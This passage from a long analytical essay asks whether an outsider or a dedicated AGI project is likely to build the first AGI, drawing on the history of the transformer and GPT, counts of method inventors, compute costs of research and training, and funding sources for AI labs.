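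Nuclear weapons, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, were a much larger jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They came from a dedicated project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace suggests this sharp rise in spending may be one reason for the jump. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, which fits Christiano's argument that people spend heavily on anything that promises a large gain.

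AGI could be an exception to the general rule that large jumps in progress are rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers several reasons for thinking so, including the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps were still rare. It finds none of the arguments convincing but regards the question as open.

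Their results are strong evidence against AGI arriving without warning, but weaker evidence against an outsider taking the lead. They looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, but if competitors are months apart, a one-year jump would be enough to put an outsider in front.

Steady progress can also take people by surprise. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only roughly. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. A company that owned this AI might find it mildly useful one year and more capable than its staff the next.

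### How language models compare with these predictions

The first widely general AI systems came from scaling up text prediction, which was not on hairyfigment's list. GPT-3's generality was a by-product in the sense that it learned to translate and answer questions because those abilities helped it predict the next word. But OpenAI had been looking for general ability from the start, so it did not find it by accident. Manfred was right about who would demonstrate it first, but hairyfigment was closer on the key idea, since outsiders invented the transformer and Google soon had commercial uses for it.

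Drexler was right that companies would increasingly automate AI research, but his picture of AI as specialised services has held up less well. He pointed out that a translation system could improve by learning from broader collections of text. Developers found that a system trained on broad enough text could also write code and summarise documents. Many companies now sell specialised services that run on a general model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Shah's prediction that one large system would outperform separate parts has held up better, which puts outsiders who cannot afford to train such a system at a disadvantage.

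Christiano's account fits best so far. OpenAI released weaker versions before stronger ones, and investors put far more money into dedicated projects once they saw what the early models could do. Yudkowsky can fairly point to the transformer as a major insight, and to the many abilities that seemed to appear together when OpenAI made GPT-3 about a hundred times the size of GPT-2. But that increase in size took a great deal of compute, whereas the old scenario involved a small team in a basement. Yudkowsky considered GPT-3's generality shallow, and if AGI still requires a deeper insight, an outsider could find it.

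The episode also suggests how a dedicated project can beat outsiders to a first demonstration. Google Brain, an outsider, was training large text models at the same time as OpenAI, and might well have produced something like GPT-3 a year or two later if OpenAI had never existed.

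## Who invented the parts of today's general-purpose AI?

Today's general-purpose AI models combine methods that many teams developed for different reasons. The table lists ten of these methods and the team that first presented each one publicly in roughly its present form.

| Component | Year | Team | Purpose at the time | Dedicated project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | 1999 | Nvidia | Faster 3D graphics in computer games | No |
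| Attention | 2014 | Jacobs University Bremen and University of Montreal | Translating long sentences | No |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google and University of Toronto | Faster and better translation | No |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Teaching AI goals that are hard to express as a formula | Yes |
| Generative pre-training of a transformer | 2018 | OpenAI | One model for many language tasks | Yes |
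| Scaling laws | 2020 | OpenAI | Predicting how much larger language models improve | Yes |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | Helping transformers keep track of word order | No |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | Google Brain | Solving problems that take several steps | No |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | DeepMind | Finding the best model size for a given amount of compute | Yes |
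| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2024 | OpenAI | Getting models to think before they answer | Yes |

Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* describes a neural network from 2003 that learned to predict the next word, much as today's models do. The idea took about a decade to catch on because such networks were slow to train. Graphics chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, which is as useful for training neural networks as for drawing images. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network, on two graphics chips made for gamers, and many others soon bought their own.

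To train a model from human feedback, developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, train a second network to predict those choices, and then train the main model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Scaling laws are formulas for how much a language model improves as its developers add parameters, text and compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper revised them and showed that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows a model worked examples so that it writes out its own reasoning. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones.

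Outsiders were first with five of the ten. But most ideas have ancestors, and going back one step changes the score:

- OpenAI credits its pre-training approach to *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, a 2015 paper by two Google researchers who wanted to classify documents.
- Academics had been training software agents on human feedback for years before OpenAI and DeepMind did.
- In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a language model on those of its own chains of reasoning that had reached correct answers.
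- Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford had trained networks to write out the steps of maths problems in 2017, so the credit for chain-of-thought prompting would move from an outsider to a dedicated project.
- Baidu Research published scaling laws in 2017. The 2020 survey of AGI projects included Baidu Research, though it was a borderline case.

By this count, outsiders were first with seven parts, dedicated projects were first with two, and one is doubtful. Some parts could be traced to earlier versions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has wanted since his teens to build a machine smarter than himself, described a network in 1991 that his group later showed to be equivalent to a simplified transformer. The search for earlier versions has no obvious stopping point, so a claim that "most of the ideas came from outside" should come with a rule for deciding what counts as the first version.

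The first three components came from outsiders, but dedicated projects produced five of the seven that followed. OpenAI and DeepMind posted their paper on human feedback on 12 June 2017, the same day that Google's researchers posted theirs on the transformer. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, so large dedicated projects could hardly have invented much before then, and the shift doesn't show that outsiders were getting worse at research.

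Some components would also have been easier to replace than others. Without rotary position embedding, developers would have used one of several other ways to represent word order, and their models would probably have been slightly worse. The transformer mattered far more, and its history shows how an idea passed from an outsider to a dedicated project.

### The translation problem

By 2014, researchers had started to translate with pairs of neural networks. The first network compressed a sentence into a list of numbers, and the second turned that list into a sentence in another language. The list was the same length however long the sentence was, so translations of long sentences were often poor. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives the example of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients to hospital. The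 French translation began well, but it rendered "based on his status as a health care worker" as a phrase meaning "depending on his state of health".

Bahdanau and his co-authors kept a separate list of numbers for every word in the original sentence. Each time the second network produced a word, it gave all the original words weights that added up to 1, then used the weighted average of their lists. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, which puts the noun first, it gave the most weight to "Area" and then worked backwards. The researchers called this attention.

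Bahdanau and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches one by a human. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. Moses, an older system with many separately tuned parts, scored 33.3. But after longer training, the network with attention slightly outperformed Moses on sentences containing only words in its vocabulary.

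Even with attention, these networks were slow because they were recurrent, meaning that they processed words one at a time and had to finish each before starting the next. This wasted most of the power of graphics chips and made it hard to connect words that were far apart. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the…" and could end with either "road" or "river". A recurrent network has to keep "bank" in memory through every word in between before it can determine which kind of bank it is.

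At least three groups tried to remove this bottleneck. DeepMind published a translation network called ByteNet in 2016, and Facebook published another, ConvS2S, in 2017. Both processed many words at once but still needed more steps to connect words further apart. The third group, at Google, designed the transformer, which connects any two words in a single step. On a standard English-to-German test, ByteNet scored 23.8, ConvS2S 25.2 and the larger version of the transformer 28.4.

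DeepMind, a dedicated project, was working on the same problem at the same time, but outsiders at Google found a better answer. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) compare their design with DeepMind's ByteNet and thank its lead author, Nal Kalchbrenner, for comments and inspiration. The dedicated project therefore gave the outsiders a little help, though this may have been unusually easy because Google owned DeepMind.

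### How the transformer works

The transformer drops recurrence and relies on attention alone. The original version represents each word as a list of 512 numbers and computes three shorter lists from it, called a query, a key and a value. To work out what "bank" means in a sentence, the network scores every word by multiplying the query for "bank" by that word's key. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. If "river" gets a high weight, the new numbers for "bank" will reflect the meaning "riverbank".

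The formula for all the words together is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that the network can barely learn from its errors. Each layer does the calculation eight times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, so one copy can track grammar while another links "it" to what it refers to.

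Within a layer, each word's update doesn't depend on the updates to the other words, so a graphics chip can update them all at once. For a 50-word sentence, attention also takes only about a tenth as much arithmetic per layer as recurrence. This advantage in arithmetic shrinks as the text gets longer and disappears at 512 words, because attention compares every word with every other.

The formula ignores word order, so on its own it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding numbers that represent each word's position. They tried two ways of choosing these numbers and got nearly identical results. Zhuiyi's later method, rotary position embedding, instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each word's position, so that a score reflects how far apart two words are.

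The transformer's inventors were slightly more ambitious than the label "translation project" suggests. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with attention, had joined a Google team that was trying to answer users' questions directly on the search page. Google had become more interested in that team's work after Apple launched Siri, because it feared Siri would take away its search traffic. One of hairyfigment's eight routes to AGI was "an improved Siri", so that guess was better than it first looks.

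The team also suspected the method was more general. An early design document described it as suitable for "various tasks", and the published paper also tests it on analysing the grammar of English sentences. With almost no adjustment, the transformer beat all but one of the earlier systems. The researchers planned to try images, audio and video next. They wanted a widely useful method but did not say they were trying to build AGI, so they still count as outsiders.

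### How OpenAI turned the transformer into GPT

OpenAI had part of the recipe before the transformer existed. Its *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (April 2017) described a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones without being told which were which. With a little extra training, it set a record of 91.8% on a small test of sentiment in film reviews. This suggested that a network could pick up other abilities by learning to predict text. The network was still recurrent, though, rather than a transformer.

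Two months later, Google researchers published the transformer. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder who knew some of them from his time at Google, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work with it. Google had released the code as well as the paper, so OpenAI could start immediately.

Another part then came from Google Brain. The original transformer had one half that read the sentence to be translated and another that wrote the translation. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) kept only the writing half, because it could handle much longer texts. They trained it to write Wikipedia articles from collections of source documents, and it produced fluent paragraphs and even whole articles.

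In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues combined the two lines of work in the first GPT, which they described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained Google Brain's version of the transformer to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in more than 7,000 unpublished books. After a little more training on each of twelve language tasks, it set records on nine. In one, it chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the previous best system.

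Other researchers had recently pre-trained networks on text and then adapted them, as OpenAI did with GPT. ULMFiT did this for classifying documents, and ELMo did something similar with a different design for each task. OpenAI described its contribution as mostly breadth, since the same model could learn very different tasks with few changes. One would expect this from an organisation that wanted general ability, although the GPT paper does not mention AGI.

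The researchers also noticed that GPT could do some tasks they hadn't yet trained it on. To judge a film review, they added "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. It was right about 80% of the time. Its scores on multiple-choice questions were still poor, but they rose steadily as it got better at predicting text. OpenAI had used only one machine with eight graphics chips, and concluded that more compute and data could improve the model a lot.

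GPT-2 followed in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on millions of web pages and described it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. On a test of answering questions about a text, it matched or beat three of the four systems it was compared with, without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples. It could also translate and summarise, though not very well. GPT-3 did many more tasks, and did them better, so 2020 is a reasonable date for the first demonstration.

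Google came close to building a general-purpose language model first. Later in 2018, its researchers released BERT, another transformer pre-trained on text, which did better than GPT on many of the same tests. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. This made it good at understanding search queries, which Google soon used it for, but bad at writing. In October 2019, seven months before GPT-3, Google's T5 handled translation, summaries and questions in a single format, although it did best with separate training for each task.

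Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had even proposed that Google replace its whole search index with a giant transformer. His colleague Łukasz Kaiser thought the idea ridiculous at the time. Uszkoreit has since said that Google could probably have had something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. He may be overconfident in hindsight, but Google clearly had the knowledge and the chips. But it was making a lot of money from search, and had less reason than OpenAI to spend heavily on a general text predictor with no obvious use.

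### A wider count

Ten hand-picked components are a small sample. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, counted the methods behind large language models more systematically. They started from a published survey of the field, traced each method to the earliest paper they could find, and checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models as of June 2023, measured by training compute, used it. Their list has 26 methods, and each had at least one company among its inventors.

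| | Methods on the list | Times adopted in the ten models | AI papers, 2010 to mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 | 10,094 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 163 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 3,329 |

Google's labs other than DeepMind were far ahead. Other developers adopted OpenAI's methods about a third as often as Google's, almost entirely because there were fewer of them. The average Google method appeared in 3.9 of the ten models and the average OpenAI method in 3.8.

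The last column helps show whether dedicated researchers are individually more likely than outsiders to find something important. OpenAI had one method on the list for every 33 papers it published, and Google had one for every 721. DeepMind published 755 papers and was responsible for at least two more of the methods, so the two dedicated projects together had about one for every 130. On this rough measure, their papers were more than five times as likely as Google's to contain a listed method.

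Some of that advantage must come from choosing the right subject. Cottier and his co-authors looked for innovations in language models, where OpenAI put much of its effort, while Google's papers cover everything from speech recognition to medical images. A count of image recognition methods would have favoured other teams. Still, the figures fit the idea that dedicated researchers were more productive in the area that turned out to matter, while outsiders produced more in total because there were so many of them.

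Cottier and colleagues also excluded methods that came only from universities, because they were comparing companies. Their list therefore omits both Bahdanau's version of attention and Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training that was standard in large language models. Including them would have made the outsiders' lead larger.

Another gap in the data may bias the results towards either outsiders or dedicated projects. The researchers had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about how they worked. None of the ten models they examined came from OpenAI or Anthropic, though three came from DeepMind. So the adoption figures mostly show what Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies used, and may be a poor guide to what went into the best models of the time.

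The researchers also count all adoptions equally, so a small change to the transformer counts for as much as the transformer itself. Some of their choices about what to include were close, and leaving out prompting, for example, would have put OpenAI behind Meta. They advise readers to treat these results with particular caution.

Finally, the study sorts inventions by company, while the question here is whether the inventors were trying to build AGI. For Google, the company label is a fairly good guide to this, because the study separates DeepMind from the rest. But Google Brain is now part of DeepMind, so if its researchers invented a successor to the transformer today, it would count as the work of a dedicated project.

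### Newer methods from small teams and Chinese companies

No comparable count exists for the methods that developers adopted in 2025 and 2026, but the origins of several are public. One of these methods is Muon, an optimiser like Adam. It adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of training data, evening out each adjustment so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in late 2024 while competing to train a small model like GPT-2 as fast as possible, and Jordan announced it in a blog post.

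In 2025, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, used Muon for GLM-4.5. This is an unusually clear case of a few people with a modest aim improving some of the world's largest models. OpenAI had hired Jordan before either model came out, so any later ideas of his would probably count as the work of a dedicated project.

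The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, in February 2024. Earlier methods usually needed a second large network to estimate what score to expect from the model. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely.

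DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. The company grew out of a hedge fund, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set it up in 2023 to pursue AGI. It was therefore a dedicated project from the start and doesn't fit the scenario of a trading firm that discovers general intelligence by accident.

Advances from China usually come from organizations that are themselves pursuing AGI, though people who count only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as AGI projects often treat them as breakthroughs from outside. ByteDance and Tsinghua University published an improved variant of GRPO in March 2025, and Alibaba published another in July. ByteDance's research team describes its aim as general intelligence. The 2020 survey found no AGI project at Alibaba, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive made AGI the company's main objective. Of the examples here,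 only Muon clearly came from outsiders.

### How secrecy affects the record

Leading developers used to publish most of their important methods, but they now keep many of them secret. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. When it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not explain how. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was also holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

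Secrecy at dedicated projects makes outsiders look more inventive than they are. Suppose dedicated projects invent 20 useful methods in a year and publish four, while outsiders invent ten and publish them all. Outsiders would have invented a third of the methods, but 71% of the published ones. If an outsider later reinvents and publishes one of the 16 secret methods, they will get the credit for that too. OpenAI may well have been using something like GRPO before DeepSeek described it.

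Secrecy can also hide dedicated projects' use of outsiders' ideas. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can check whether their latest models use Muon, rotary position embedding or an idea from an obscure university paper. If they do, a count of adoptions will miss it, just as Cottier and his co-authors could not include GPT-4. The first bias is probably larger, because the leading developers now do so much research, but there is no good way to measure either.

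The change affects who is likely to make the next discovery as well as who gets the credit. Outsiders can no longer read much of what the leading projects have learned, while the projects can still read everything that outsiders publish. In the race model, an outsider had a 21% chance of being first against ten projects when each side could use the other's work. That chance would fall to 12% if outsiders could no longer use the projects' work but the projects could still use theirs. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba still publish many of their methods.

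## Can an outsider with a good idea finish the work without huge computing resources?

The Google researchers who designed the transformer trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight graphics chips. The largest training runs now use many thousands of far more powerful chips. An outsider may therefore have enough compute to find a key idea but not to build the first finished system. Testing whether the idea is any good before building that system can also take a lot of compute.

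### How much compute it takes to find an idea

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by capping compute. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Where possible, Barnett also worked out how powerful the hardware was.

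The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including tests of alternative versions. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, could repeat all of that in about two days, at a rental cost of roughly $100. (This estimate and the similar ones below assume that a chip runs at a quarter of its top speed and costs $2 an hour.)

Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. About half also took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Renting eight H100s for a year costs around $140,000, which many start-ups and some university groups could afford.

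The compute totals suggest that the first result is about right. It could have overstated what small teams can do, because 13 of the 36 methods have no hardware estimate, and these include some that used the most compute. Eight H100s could have done the work for four of the 13 in two months or less, but would have needed about a year or longer for each of the other nine. Adding the four to the methods that Barnett knew were possible on eight H100s gives 17 or 18 out of 36.

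Some of the remaining methods took hardly any compute but needed a lot of chips at once. Researchers who want to split a model across a large cluster, for instance, have to test their method on a large cluster, even if only briefly. One such method, from 2021, needed the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s. Others took a lot of compute because researchers had to train many fairly large models. Meta's work on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, took almost 10,000 times as much compute as the transformer.

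New methods are also getting more expensive to develop. If we exclude the nine that took negligible compute, the compute used per method grew about 2.5 times a year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3 times a year, so the cost of developing a method nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, a typical method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and cost a little over $2 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but most academics could not.

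The compute used to train frontier language models has grown even faster, fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If both trends last another three years, the compute needed to develop a new method, as a fraction of the compute needed to train a leading model, will fall to about an eighth of its current level.

Barnett's totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments, which can take up a large share of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Much of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data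 and models that were never released. But even if failures multiplied the transformer's compute by ten, one H100 could repeat the work in under three weeks.

Two other gaps matter more for outsiders. Barnett counted only the compute used in the paper that introduced each method, but other researchers often had to run much larger experiments before anyone could be confident that the method worked in large models. The list also includes only successes, so it shows that many good ideas took little compute to develop, but not how many low-compute projects fail for each one that succeeds.

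### Why some ideas are worth more to large developers

Barnett's count gives every method equal weight, although some are far more useful than others. A common measure of usefulness is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. If an old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model to a certain standard and a new one takes half as much, the gain is 2.

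Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the gains were less than twofold. The combined gain over an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements must overlap.

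The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see whether the gain changed with scale. They measured how well each model predicted the next word, or piece of a word, and fitted a curve to the results for each design. At the weaker of two performance levels, a model's prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely options, compared with about 80 at the stronger level.

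| Compute needed (transformer at the weaker level = 1) | Weaker level | Stronger level |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | 27 |
| LSTM | 7.9 | about 780 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 7.9 | 29 |

Getting from the weaker level to the stronger one takes about 27 times as much compute with a transformer and about 100 times as much with an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows from about 8-fold to 29-fold. A developer with only enough compute for the weaker model would think the transformer a useful improvement, while one with more compute would think it indispensable.

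Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a gain of a factor of 352, DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they included a combined factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, the total is about 3,360.

Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts half as much as a hundredfold gain. On that scale, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of the total. Both give larger gains with more compute, so developers with the most compute have benefited most from better methods. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be about twentyfold, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

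These are very long extrapolations. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, and the 2023 estimate is for more than 10,000 times as much compute. If the transformer's advantage grows 25% slower or faster than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, called the extrapolation heroic. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow their gap with transformers. But the transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the total across the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

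They may even have underestimated how much scale matters. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the network. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that put the gain at sevenfold and twentyfold, and in both it increases with compute.

### Can an outsider tell which ideas matter?

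Barnett thinks compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the development of better methods dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might slow it substantially. These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Barnett counts ideas and Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute those ideas save. The transformer was among the methods on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop, and in the other study it saved by far the most. Its inventors found it using eight chips, but developers with thousands of chips got most of the benefit.

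The transformer's inventors could also see early on that it was good. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. Other ideas may be much harder to recognise. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the existing one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, which is about how fast the transformer's advantage grew. It would match the existing method at 10¹⁹ FLOP and be 128 times as efficient at 10²⁶, roughly the scale of a frontier training run. An outsider who tested it at 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably give up on it.

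Small experiments have misled large developers too. In its 2020 scaling laws paper, OpenAI recommended training overly large models on too little text, partly because the models it had tested were so small. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from correcting this mistake is only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 18 at 10²⁴. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which made the correction, used about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer. Eight H100s would need more than a year and a half to repeat it.

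The opposite error is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good in small models but not in large ones. Better training data may be an example. In an experiment published for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han trained small models with methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data produced a gain of 12, and the newer methods a gain of only 3.7.

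This looks promising for outsiders, since anybody can use a small model to test a new way of filtering web pages. But Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text too. They also think many new methods help mainly by making very large training runs possible, and an experiment on small models cannot measure that benefit.

Developers with a lot of compute have an advantage in both finding and using some key ideas. Forethought argues that more compute reduces the need for good judgement. Once an idea has a gain of 100, even a badly built version will clearly beat a carefully tuned rival. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a large developer would probably have found it fairly easily. An outsider's best chance is with an idea that already helps in small models, or one with a theoretical case strong enough that somebody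 else will pay to test it.

Gundlach and colleagues were a small team, but they were able to challenge a widely held view of how AI progresses. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. Somebody with far more compute would still have to check whether their curves hold at the scale that matters.

### What it costs to train a leading model

Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, released in July 2025. The training took around 246 million hours of H100 time, so eight H100s would have needed about 3,500 years. These figures are uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. At that point, the most expensive known training run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI hasn't estimated every model's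 cost, so the true record may be higher.

A developer also has to pay for experiments and for running its models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Universities now produce very few notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 from 2025, of which companies made 87, or 91.6%. Universities made one alone and five jointly with companies. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models partly for being state of the art, so it favours developers with large budgets. A university could also have a key idea without training a notable model, and this count would not include it.

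Universities developed seven of the 36 methods on Barnett's list, and five of them needed hardware less powerful than three H100s. One of these five was FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. Another of the seven needed the equivalent of about 400 H100s, so academics do sometimes get access to large clusters. But the largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

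To match a $490 million training run with $1 million, an outsider would need methods 490 times as efficient as those used in that run. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The switch from LSTMs to transformers comes close to what the outsider would need, with an estimated gain of 352 times at 2023 levels of compute. An outsider who made another discovery of that size could in principle match a leading model on a small budget, provided that it worked on almost the first try.

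The outsider would also have to keep the idea secret. If the leading developers learned of it, they could use it with hundreds of times as much compute. If the idea's gain grew with scale, as the transformer's did, they would also benefit more from it than the outsider. To build the first AGI, the outsider would have to surpass existing models, not just match them. If an AGI takes ten times as much compute as Grok 4 with current methods, the outsider needs a 4,900-fold efficiency gain.

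Some methods produce a capable model with less compute, but they mostly help developers catch up with existing models. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT for about 3% of the training compute. Distillation is a poor way to get ahead of everyone because somebody must already have trained the larger model.

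An outsider could also wait for the necessary compute to fall. According to a guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, though the rate could be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute could reach the same level two years later. It would probably take longer, since Gundlach and colleagues found that methods have improved more slowly for small developers. Either way, the outsider would eventually have an AGI, but someone else would have built one first.

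An outsider that finished first would therefore probably be one of the many organisations that already had a lot of compute. OpenAI's data centres were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, out of about 17 million worldwide. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than developing and running frontier models. A cloud provider or a social media company could move enough of its chips to a single training run if it had a good enough reason. But a company that spent half a billion dollars training one very general model would almost certainly have become a dedicated project by then.

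## How do sources of funding shape which team arrives first?

Many funders could give a team the $140,000 it takes to rent eight H100s for a year, but far fewer could pay half a billion dollars for a training run. Funders also differ in how long they will wait for results, what they want in return and whether they let researchers publish. All of these differences affect an outsider's chance of being first.

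| Source | Example | Amount | How long the funder waits | What the funder wants | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of a large company | Google and DeepMind | Over £1 billion a year | Many years, while the parent is rich | Research the parent can use | Open at first, now more selective |
| Outside investors | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Years, if the company keeps growing | A valuable company | Open at first, now mostly secret |
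| A founder's or trading firm's own money | High-Flyer and DeepSeek | At least $150 million | As long as the founder likes | Whatever the founder wants | Mostly open |
| Governments | Fifth Generation, Human Brain Project | $400 million to $700 million over ten years | About ten years | An agreed plan | Mostly open, except for some military work |
| Philanthropy | OpenAI before 2019 | About $130 million | Several years | Progress on the donor's cause | Mostly open |

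### Profits of a large company

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $600 million, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020), though reports of the price differ. DeepMind had very little to sell, and Google covered its losses for years. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, slightly more than the year before, and Google waived a £1.1 billion loan (Thomson, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, 2020).

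DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. But its customers were other Google companies, so the profit mostly reflected how much Google chose to pay. This was still true in 2024, when DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* recorded income of £1,325 million, all of it research fees from the rest of the group. Google had promised in writing to support the company for at least another year.

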